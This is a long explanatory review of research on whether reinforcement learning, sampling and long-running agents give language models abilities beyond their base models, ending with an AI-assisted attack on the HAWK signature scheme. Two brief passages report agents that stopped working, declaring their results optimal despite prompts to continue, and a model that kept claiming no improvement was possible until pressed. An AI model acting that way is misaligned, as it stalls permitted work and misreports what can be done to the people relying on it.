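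Contamination may not fully explain these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo2 on strings of random tokens, paired with an instruction to solve the math problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real math problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of such gains an open question.

All these gains also depend on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that RLVR should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training, and that some studies compare it with a weaker baseline.

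### Better answers by sampling alone

If RLVR only makes a base model's best answers more frequent, a better sampling method might do the same without any training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to favour whole answers that have high probability under the base model. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. At a temperature of 0.25, the model picks the second word 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much greater than 0.4⁴. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead gives the single answer an 84% chance, because 0.4⁴ is much greater than three times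 0.2⁴.

No computer can list every possible answer, so the method works by revision. It writes a stretch of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it and usually keeps the new version if the model rates it as more likely. It does this ten times for each stretch of 192 tokens. It needs no answer key, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with RLVR done on mathematics problems:

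| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the base model's sampling temperature produced two thirds of RLVR's gain in mathematics, and Karan and Du's method produced 87%. Their method also kept improving with more samples after RLVR had levelled off. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

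Karan and Du's method did worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it with a newer Qwen model on AIME problems. RLVR raised the model's score on 120 problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, but on the 2024 and 2025 problems Karan and Du's method was no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token.

The researchers then let the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check its work, cut its score to 4.5%.

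The base model could therefore do most of the writing, but it needed help at a few points, and no simple rule could provide that help. One could call this elicitation, because the base model could already do most of the reasoning, or a new ability, because knowing when to stop and check is a skill.

With 256 tries, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Training had evidently taught the model useful choices that were not apparent from its own pass@256.

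### What pass@k leaves out

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted a correct answer only if an AI judge also approved the reasoning, because blind guessing does so well on the AIME when a model gets many attempts. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The trained model showed no improvement over the base model on Minerva.

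That result depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number midway through each of 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. This weakens the result without refuting it, because a judge that misses one changed number might still reject a wild guess. For now, the best evidence against luck comes from the programming results and the small number of answers that people checked by hand.

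A high pass@k is also weak evidence of reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting the problems that a model solves at or above a chosen success rate. In the two-problem example, the base model solves both problems at a threshold of 1% and neither at 50%, while the trained model solves one at either threshold. Pass@k is equivalent to a weighted average of the share of problems solved at each threshold, and at k = 256 the weighted average threshold is only about 0.4%.

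If the base model answers problem B 256 times, two or three answers will probably be right but, as with Codex, something has to pick them out. Taking the most common answer often doesn't help. On the 2024 AIME, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested found the right answer to 36.7% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, but its most common answer was right for only 16.7%. Hidden abilities still matter for safety, because someone may find a way to bring them out, but for most users, what the trained model can do depends mostly on its reliability.

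Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer that had fairly short training. The run that became narrower between steps 150 and 450 was less than a twentieth as long as DeepSeek's 10,400-step run. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in The Decoder, noted that the models had trained only on two standard sets of mathematics problems, which he thought were good for controlled experiments but "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training".

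A fall in the total number of problems a model can solve can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do, and some later experiments with longer or more carefully staged training found that it could.

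## Evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities

To take a model past its base model, training has to get a reward out of problems that the model always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this by showing the model a few worked solutions first. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and put each through three rounds of training. A round had three steps:

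1. The model tried each training problem 256 times, and the researchers sorted the problems by how many tries the first correct answer took.
2. A second model, the teacher, wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of the problems that the first model had solved rarely or never. The first model then learned to copy them.
3. The model practised with ordinary RLVR, on a range of problems chosen so that enough of them would produce both successes and failures.

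If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With 16 attempts, that chance is 0.16% when p is 1 in 10,000, 15% when p is 1 in 100, and almost 100% when p is one half. A few worked solutions therefore only have to raise p enough for RLVR to improve it further, even if the model is still not good at the problem.

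On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the trained models' average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models failed to solve a total of 538 problems after 256 tries per problem, and the trained models solved 226 of them.

The base models would probably have solved some of those 226 problems on a second run, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing all 256 tries. The trained models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason got only 15.2% on MATH500 with one try, less than half of what Wang and colleagues' much smaller Qwen model scored before reinforcement learning. If the test was cutting off long answers, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish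 before the cutoff.

Cai and colleagues didn't test a model that had only copied the teacher, so their result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Ordinary RLVR also had very uneven effects. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### Partial credit

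Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used no teacher in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so no solution could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept only robots whose tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries each.

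Ordinary RLVR made no progress because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. A program that sorted 14 of 20 robots correctly scored higher than one that sorted 11, so the model could learn from a group of failures. This partial reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fully correct programs were still very rare. The researchers then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

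The long wait makes sense given the number of attempts. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, for 768 attempts in all. Even if only 1 attempt in 10,000 had succeeded, the model would have had about 35 successes to learn from over 450 steps. Training can therefore use successes that are much too rare to show up in a pass@128 test.

Practice on easier puzzles also worked when they involved matching patterns of colours, but not when they involved treating the colours as the digits of a number, although both kinds were about equally hard. In a more difficult family of Manufactoria puzzles, even giving the model partial credit never led to a complete solution.

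Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Afterwards it could often combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, and its success rate on several such combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%. It still almost always failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

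### Longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL experiment, also from 2025, tested whether reinforcement learning just needs more training time. According to Sun and colleagues, the trained model went beyond its base model on puzzles drawn with letters on a grid, which the base model did poorly on.

In *Scaling Up RL*, a related NVIDIA report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) explain how they kept such a run going. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model gradually came to dominate the training objective and made each update smaller. When progress stalled or scores fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, much as the DeepSeek researchers had done. They also sampled at a high temperature to keep the attempts varied,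 and skipped problems on which the attempts all succeeded or all failed.

Resetting the reference lets many small changes add up. If each stage of training can make a useful approach five times as likely, eight stages can raise its probability from one in a million to 39%. At first, though, an approach that rare will hardly ever appear and earn a reward, so something else has to make it more common, such as success on an easier problem that calls for a similar approach.

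The model's first-try scores rose by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came only from formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The model made little progress on several harder types of puzzle, which the researchers attributed to missing skills or background knowledge. They didn't measure pass@k at large k, so these gains could still be elicitation.

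Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *Ring-Zero*, on a model with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its first-try score kept climbing. They concluded that reinforcement learning first finds new ways of reasoning and then makes them more reliable. They also called pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound", but the curve doesn't establish that, because it would also level off if the model had nothing more to learn from the training problems.

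### Combining skills

A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters, then tested it on combinations of them. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, then f(abc) is cba and g(f(abc)) is ccbbaa.

Yuan and colleagues explain in an online summary that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. After reinforcement learning on simple combinations, the model could combine functions it had never seen together and handle longer chains than it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

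Other experiments confirm that practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but still failed most problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, so transfer works much better from combined tasks to separate skills than the reverse. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

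Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first copied some worked two-part solutions. Without those solutions, the model learned nothing, even though it could do every part separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Examples of combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as much training.

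The starting model may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with a general language model, which had probably been trained on a lot of text in which people apply one procedure to the result of another. Their reinforcement learning may have built on what the model learned from that text.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the order in which a model learns to combine skills. The model had to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It learned balanced expressions such as (2 × 3) + (4 × 5) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 9 − (2 × (7 − 4)). It also solved problems with more numbers than it had practised with, and with arrangements it had never practised. The ability to combine skills evidently depends on the shape of the combination as well as its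 length.

### How a model builds shortcuts

It is hard to know what was in a general language model's pretraining text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language's rules replace groups of letters with single letters. For example, one rule turns ae into c and another turns bc into a. The model must reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder puzzles, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens.

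Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries at each. Afterwards, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 tries. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check how the model did this. At first, training made it better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 training steps, it began to merge rules into one step, for instance by turning bae directly into a instead of going through bc. By about training step 12,500, merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps, and by the end of training most merged steps were shortcuts the model had used before.

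The researchers also tried training the model to copy its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because the reward checked only the format and the final letter, and successful attempts often contained invalid steps. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Copying the successes teaches the model to use that step half the time. The reinforcement learning update depends on the step's share in successes minus its share in failures, 50% minus 75%, so it makes the step less likely.

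These shortcuts are new in a limited sense. The model could already apply every rule they were made of, and with a higher token limit it might have solved some of the puzzles without them. The shortcuts hardly developed when pretraining included just as many reductions but fewer in a row.

A test on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave a similar result. The researchers taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, again with too few tokens for the harder circuits. They tested it on 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, with 16 tries per circuit. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries per circuit. The trained model also correctly applied a simplification that it had never been shown or needed in training, on 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers looked for it.

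### Models that write their own tasks

All these methods need a supply of problems of the right difficulty. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, a language model writes its own tasks and then trains on solving them. By the formula above, the most useful tasks are those the model solves about half the time, so the system should write harder tasks as the model improves to stay near that level. In Go, self-play keeps the difficulty matched to the model's ability by giving it an equally strong opponent.

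A task that a model writes for itself still needs a reliable answer. If the model writes a short program and asks what it will print, a computer can run the program to find out. If the model writes a word problem, nobody has worked out the answer, so the system may have to treat the model's most common answer as correct. That works while the model is usually right. As the problems get harder, the most common answer is wrong more often and training reinforces the mistake, so progress should level off or reverse. Even with a perfect checker, a model might keep writing variations on the kinds of problem it already knows.

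Tang and colleagues used a simpler loop, in which the model wrote the worked solutions to problems supplied by people. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, they collected the model's shortest correct solutions, cut redundant passages and trained the original base model on them. The first-try score on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and more reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%. This is roughly one round of Cotton-Barratt's loop for turning slow answers into better quick ones.

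### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning separately

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models on generated arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, such as questions about the number of animals in a zoo. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems of different lengths. An answer counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses were excluded.

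On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved first-try scores but never pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. The models could solve problems with 11 to 14 operations only occasionally. When they practised on these, pass@128 rose on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Practice on problems that were too easy or much too hard gave no such gain.

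The researchers also varied the share of pretraining examples that came from a second setting, with different characters and objects. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not carry the models' skills over to that setting. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning could do so even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting were all very simple.

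Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and additional next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best first-try scores on problems of that length, while using 80% worked better on longer problems. In this experiment at least, imitation was the more efficient way to make the model reliable on problems with worked solutions, and reinforcement learning was more useful for extending its ability to longer ones.

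### Why the share of computation matters

The split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning also matters for the argument about a ceiling. If a developer uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning, it can do ten times as much reinforcement learning with only 9% more computation in total. Progress can then be very fast, even if more pretraining no longer helps. But once the two stages use the same amount of computation, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress might then slow because of the computation required, at whatever level of ability the model has reached.

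Reinforcement learning also gets less information from each token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. Tang and colleagues' model wrote an average of about 20,800 tokens per answer in its most thorough mode. Cotton-Barratt's guess that whatever replaced imitation would be slower could therefore still be right once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget.

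### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Pretraining covers mathematics and programming heavily, and Yue and colleagues' base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough tries. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* criticizes the use of pass@k on such tasks for the same reason. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model got 29 school problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. The clearest new abilities appeared on puzzles that researchers had designed to be unfamiliar or just out of reach.

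The choice of problems explains only part of these results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used ordinary mathematics problems and found that a trained model scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model when each had up to 128 tries per problem. But gains outside designed puzzles can also be very small. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that could use a search tool to answer questions. On one set of 100 questions, the trained model solved 81 at least once in 64 tries, and the base model solved 77.

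Longer training can also help, but not always. Yue and colleagues' models lost some of their range as training went on, whereas the Manufactoria model would have seemed a failure if Sun and colleagues had stopped after 400 steps. A long run seems to help when it keeps the model's attempts varied and includes problems that the model can only just solve. On a fixed set of familiar problems, it mostly strengthens methods that already work.

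Researchers also disagree about what counts as new. In these experiments, reinforcement learning built new procedures out of skills that the model already had at least in weak form, and it failed when a necessary skill was missing. If only those underlying skills count as abilities, then training added none. But that claim is much too weak to support the ceiling argument, because people also make most discoveries by combining things they know. A beginner could have made any of AlphaGo's individual moves, including move 37. Mathematical proofs likewise consist of small valid steps. If a model can find longer and longer combinations of those steps, with a program to check the result, there is no obvious reason why it would stop at the longest ones that people have found.

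## Search and long reasoning at the time of use

A model can also look for longer combinations of steps without further training by using more inference-time compute, an approach called test-time scaling. Even if its quick answers were never better than those of the people it learned from, it could write thousands, keep the best and build on it.

### Drawing many answers

In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times and a verifier picks out an answer that works. Suppose a problem needs an unusual idea, which the model has once in 1,000 tries on average. By the pass@k formula, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 63% with 1,000 samples and 99% with 5,000. A person who has the idea equally rarely will probably never solve the problem, because few people make 1,000 attempts at one problem. A model could therefore surpass people by using ideas that people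 are able to have but almost never do.

The verifier has to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, about one is right, so the verifier accepts that one and about ten wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples doesn't raise that share, because the verifier accepts proportionally more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

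Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, and s the chance that the verifier accepts a sample, right or wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer and the system submits one accepted answer at random, its chance of being right after N samples is

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the result can't exceed p/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. With p = 0.001, the formula gives:

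| | 1 sample | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one sample is right | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| Submitted answer is right, if the verifier accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers | 0.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Submitted answer is right, if it accepts 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 98% |

With the weaker verifier, performance is limited by picking out correct answers rather than by generating them. A second check that also accepted 1% of wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 91%, but only if its errors were independent of the first's. Real checks often fail on the same answers. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

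### What the early experiments found

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling with up to 10,000 tries per problem. The share of problems solved at least once often rose by a similar amount each time the number of tries grew tenfold. On a set of real software issues, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one try per issue and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one try. Each try cost less than a cent, so 250 came to about $1.80 per issue. But the working solutions were identified using the benchmark's own scoring tests, and a programmer with a new bug would have to write such tests first.

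Most of the gain disappeared when no program could check the answers. For a small Llama model on competition mathematics, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Even the 98.4% overstates the model's success, because it counts any answer that matches the key. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some matching answers rest on faulty reasoning, that this is more common on harder problems, and that more sampling doesn't fix it.

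Some problems also remain unsolved after many tries. According to Iyengar, the same Llama model solves the problems in this set on an average of 27% of tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them, but they solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, an older family of models called Pythia failed every programming contest problem, even with 10,000 tries at each.

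Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the tests sometimes pass wrong programs, a weak model can't match a single try by a strong enough one, however many tries it gets. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten. Iyengar found that wrong programs from better models are more likely to pass the tests than wrong programs from weaker models, so using better models doesn't remove the problem.

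### Voting and searching step by step

Taking a majority vote among a model's answers requires no verifier. If a model answers the earlier sum correctly, with 2,418, seven times in ten and says 2,733 the rest of the time, a vote among 11 samples is right 92% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the vote is wrong 92% of the time, and taking more samples makes it wrong more often. Voting can make a model better than the people it copied, as it did for the chess models, but an idea the model produces once in 1,000 tries will lose the vote.

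Tree search evaluates partial solutions, so the model doesn't have to get a whole answer right in one attempt. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the model picks a good step half the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in a trillion tries. But if a checker can detect after each step whether the proof is still on track, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 80 in all. With a good enough checker, a model with only ordinary skill at choosing steps could find proofs that are too long for any person to find.

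Such a checker is hard to build. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not lead to a solution. If the checker wrongly abandons the right path 10% of the time at each step, and the search can't return to paths it has dropped, the search stays on the right path for all 40 steps only 1.5% of the time. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions from millions of finished games, but few research problems have that many finished examples.

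### Thinking for longer

Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer when they check their work and go back to fix mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, it finishes with none left 61% of the time. Backtracking could therefore let a model correctly complete much longer arguments than it could in one pass, perhaps longer than a person would have the patience to check.

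OpenAI previewed its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Its results suggested that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used for reasoning, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much computation as the last.

More recent work finds that the returns depend heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute. They allowed millions of tokens per run, had each model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and let it submit many answers. These are the average gains over the largest budget that evaluators normally use:

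| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
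| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests could show little gain because their usual budgets were already large. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. But a budget hundreds of times larger produced almost no gain in medicine, while all ten models in a separate set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

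Selecting the right answer also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting more than one answer added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Even for the lower figure, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, so a user would still have to work out which one was right.

Newer models gained more from large amounts of compute, especially on hard tasks. McFadyen and colleagues concluded that tests that allow little compute increasingly understate what the best models can do. That is a problem for anyone who uses such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous.

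Longer thinking eventually stops helping. On *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, moving Claude Opus 4.6 from its low to its high thinking setting helped about as much as switching from one leading model to another, but GPT-5.4 Pro did not do measurably better at its top setting than at the one below. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandon a correct answer as they keep reasoning, and noted that 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much as 500.

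### Agents that work for days

An agent is a model that uses tools and then uses the results to choose its next step. Several agents can divide a problem, check one another's work and continue for days. They could exceed human ability by reading more, testing more ideas and building on each other's partial results.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents build on earlier work by comparing long runs with starting again many times and keeping the best result. If ten attempts compete with one, and all 11 are equally likely to be the best, the group of ten wins with odds of 10 to 1, which is a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale. Starting again therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in computation, on any task. An agent that learns as it works should gain more.

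The researchers gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. Several agents beat the 400-point rate at first, but all four fell below it at the largest budgets. On one packing problem, after 38 million tokens, continuing was worse than starting again. Three separate sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, winning about four times in five. They also beat ten short sessions. One explanation is that an agent commits to an approach early and then keeps polishing it.

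By contrast, the strongest human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days made larger gains with each doubling of time. In the one contest where the researchers compared people and agents by elapsed time, the top ten people overtook two agents whose progress had levelled off within their three-day runs. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because it follows those who finished at the top, who are likely to have improved late. Still, it is good evidence that those agents did not accumulate understanding of a problem as the best people do.

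Later models may be better at this. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents tried to speed up AI software, one long run beat the best of several short ones in nine of 12 comparisons with equal computing time. OpenAI's Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with short runs on three.

Agents can also stop working. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because each resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. In another run, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score, so the second agent's work was wasted.

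### The attack on HAWK

The clearest case of long search beating expert review is an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of public review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to roughly halve the scheme's strength.

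HAWK's secret is a tidy description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Everyone except the owner sees only a scrambled description. Recovering a tidy one requires finding very short steps between grid points, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could at least halve the dimensions. They didn't have such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

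The missing symmetry came from the number system on which HAWK is built. Its numbers are combinations of powers of ζ, a complex number that gives 1 when raised to a certain power. Three operations on this system undo themselves when repeated. One is complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain that all the earlier attacks of this type they knew of had used only complex conjugation. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ instead:

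1. From the public key alone, the attacker computes a new lattice with n dimensions, where the original has 2n. One of its shortest vectors records how the secret key changes when ζ becomes −ζ.
2. A method published by Léo Ducas finds the shortest vectors by searching in only n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time.
3. The right vector supplies the missing symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method turns it into a key that can sign messages.

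The estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version its designers had offered as a challenge, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program recovers a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The estimate for HAWK-512, one of the versions intended for use, fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK uncompetitive, so its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

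Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. A team of agents read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then found a way to make it work. A single long chain of reasoning might have ended with the rejection.

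HAWK also had an almost perfect verifier, because researchers could test a recovered key by checking whether the official software accepted messages signed with it. Anthropic's other result from the same project, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, had no such test, since the attack takes far too much computation to run. The model found and refined the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At first, the model also kept answering that no improvement was possible, and the researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing.

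The cost of a success can be misleading if it leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten new mathematical results, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it tried. If it spent that much on every problem and the model solved one in 20, each result cost up to $40,000.

### A new ability, or more of the same thinking

People who know HAWK well tend to describe the attack as a short step from existing work. The attack uses methods by Ducas and Pulles, who both helped design HAWK. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says the harder part is finding the right direction. The university adds that a person reached similar results later that week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped.

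Cong Ling, whose team had been working on attacks on HAWK, was more impressed. In a message quoted in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), Ling called it a historic moment in which AI had beaten humans at breaking codes. Saarinen notes that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. These accounts are compatible, because every specialist can miss a step that looks modest in hindsight.

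*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI companies' accounts of 11 mathematical problems with 58 papers by people on the same problems. The companies' accounts put more emphasis on settling the problem and connecting ideas across fields, while the human papers explained more about methods, limits and further questions. This fits the idea that long search mostly recombines what is known, but what each side published may differ from how it found the results.

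Quantity alone also doesn't explain the results. Pythia made 10,000 tries at each programming problem and solved none, and Anthropic says that a year before the HAWK attack, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Search multiplies whatever ability training has produced. Similarly, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026) that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced many more results. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly.

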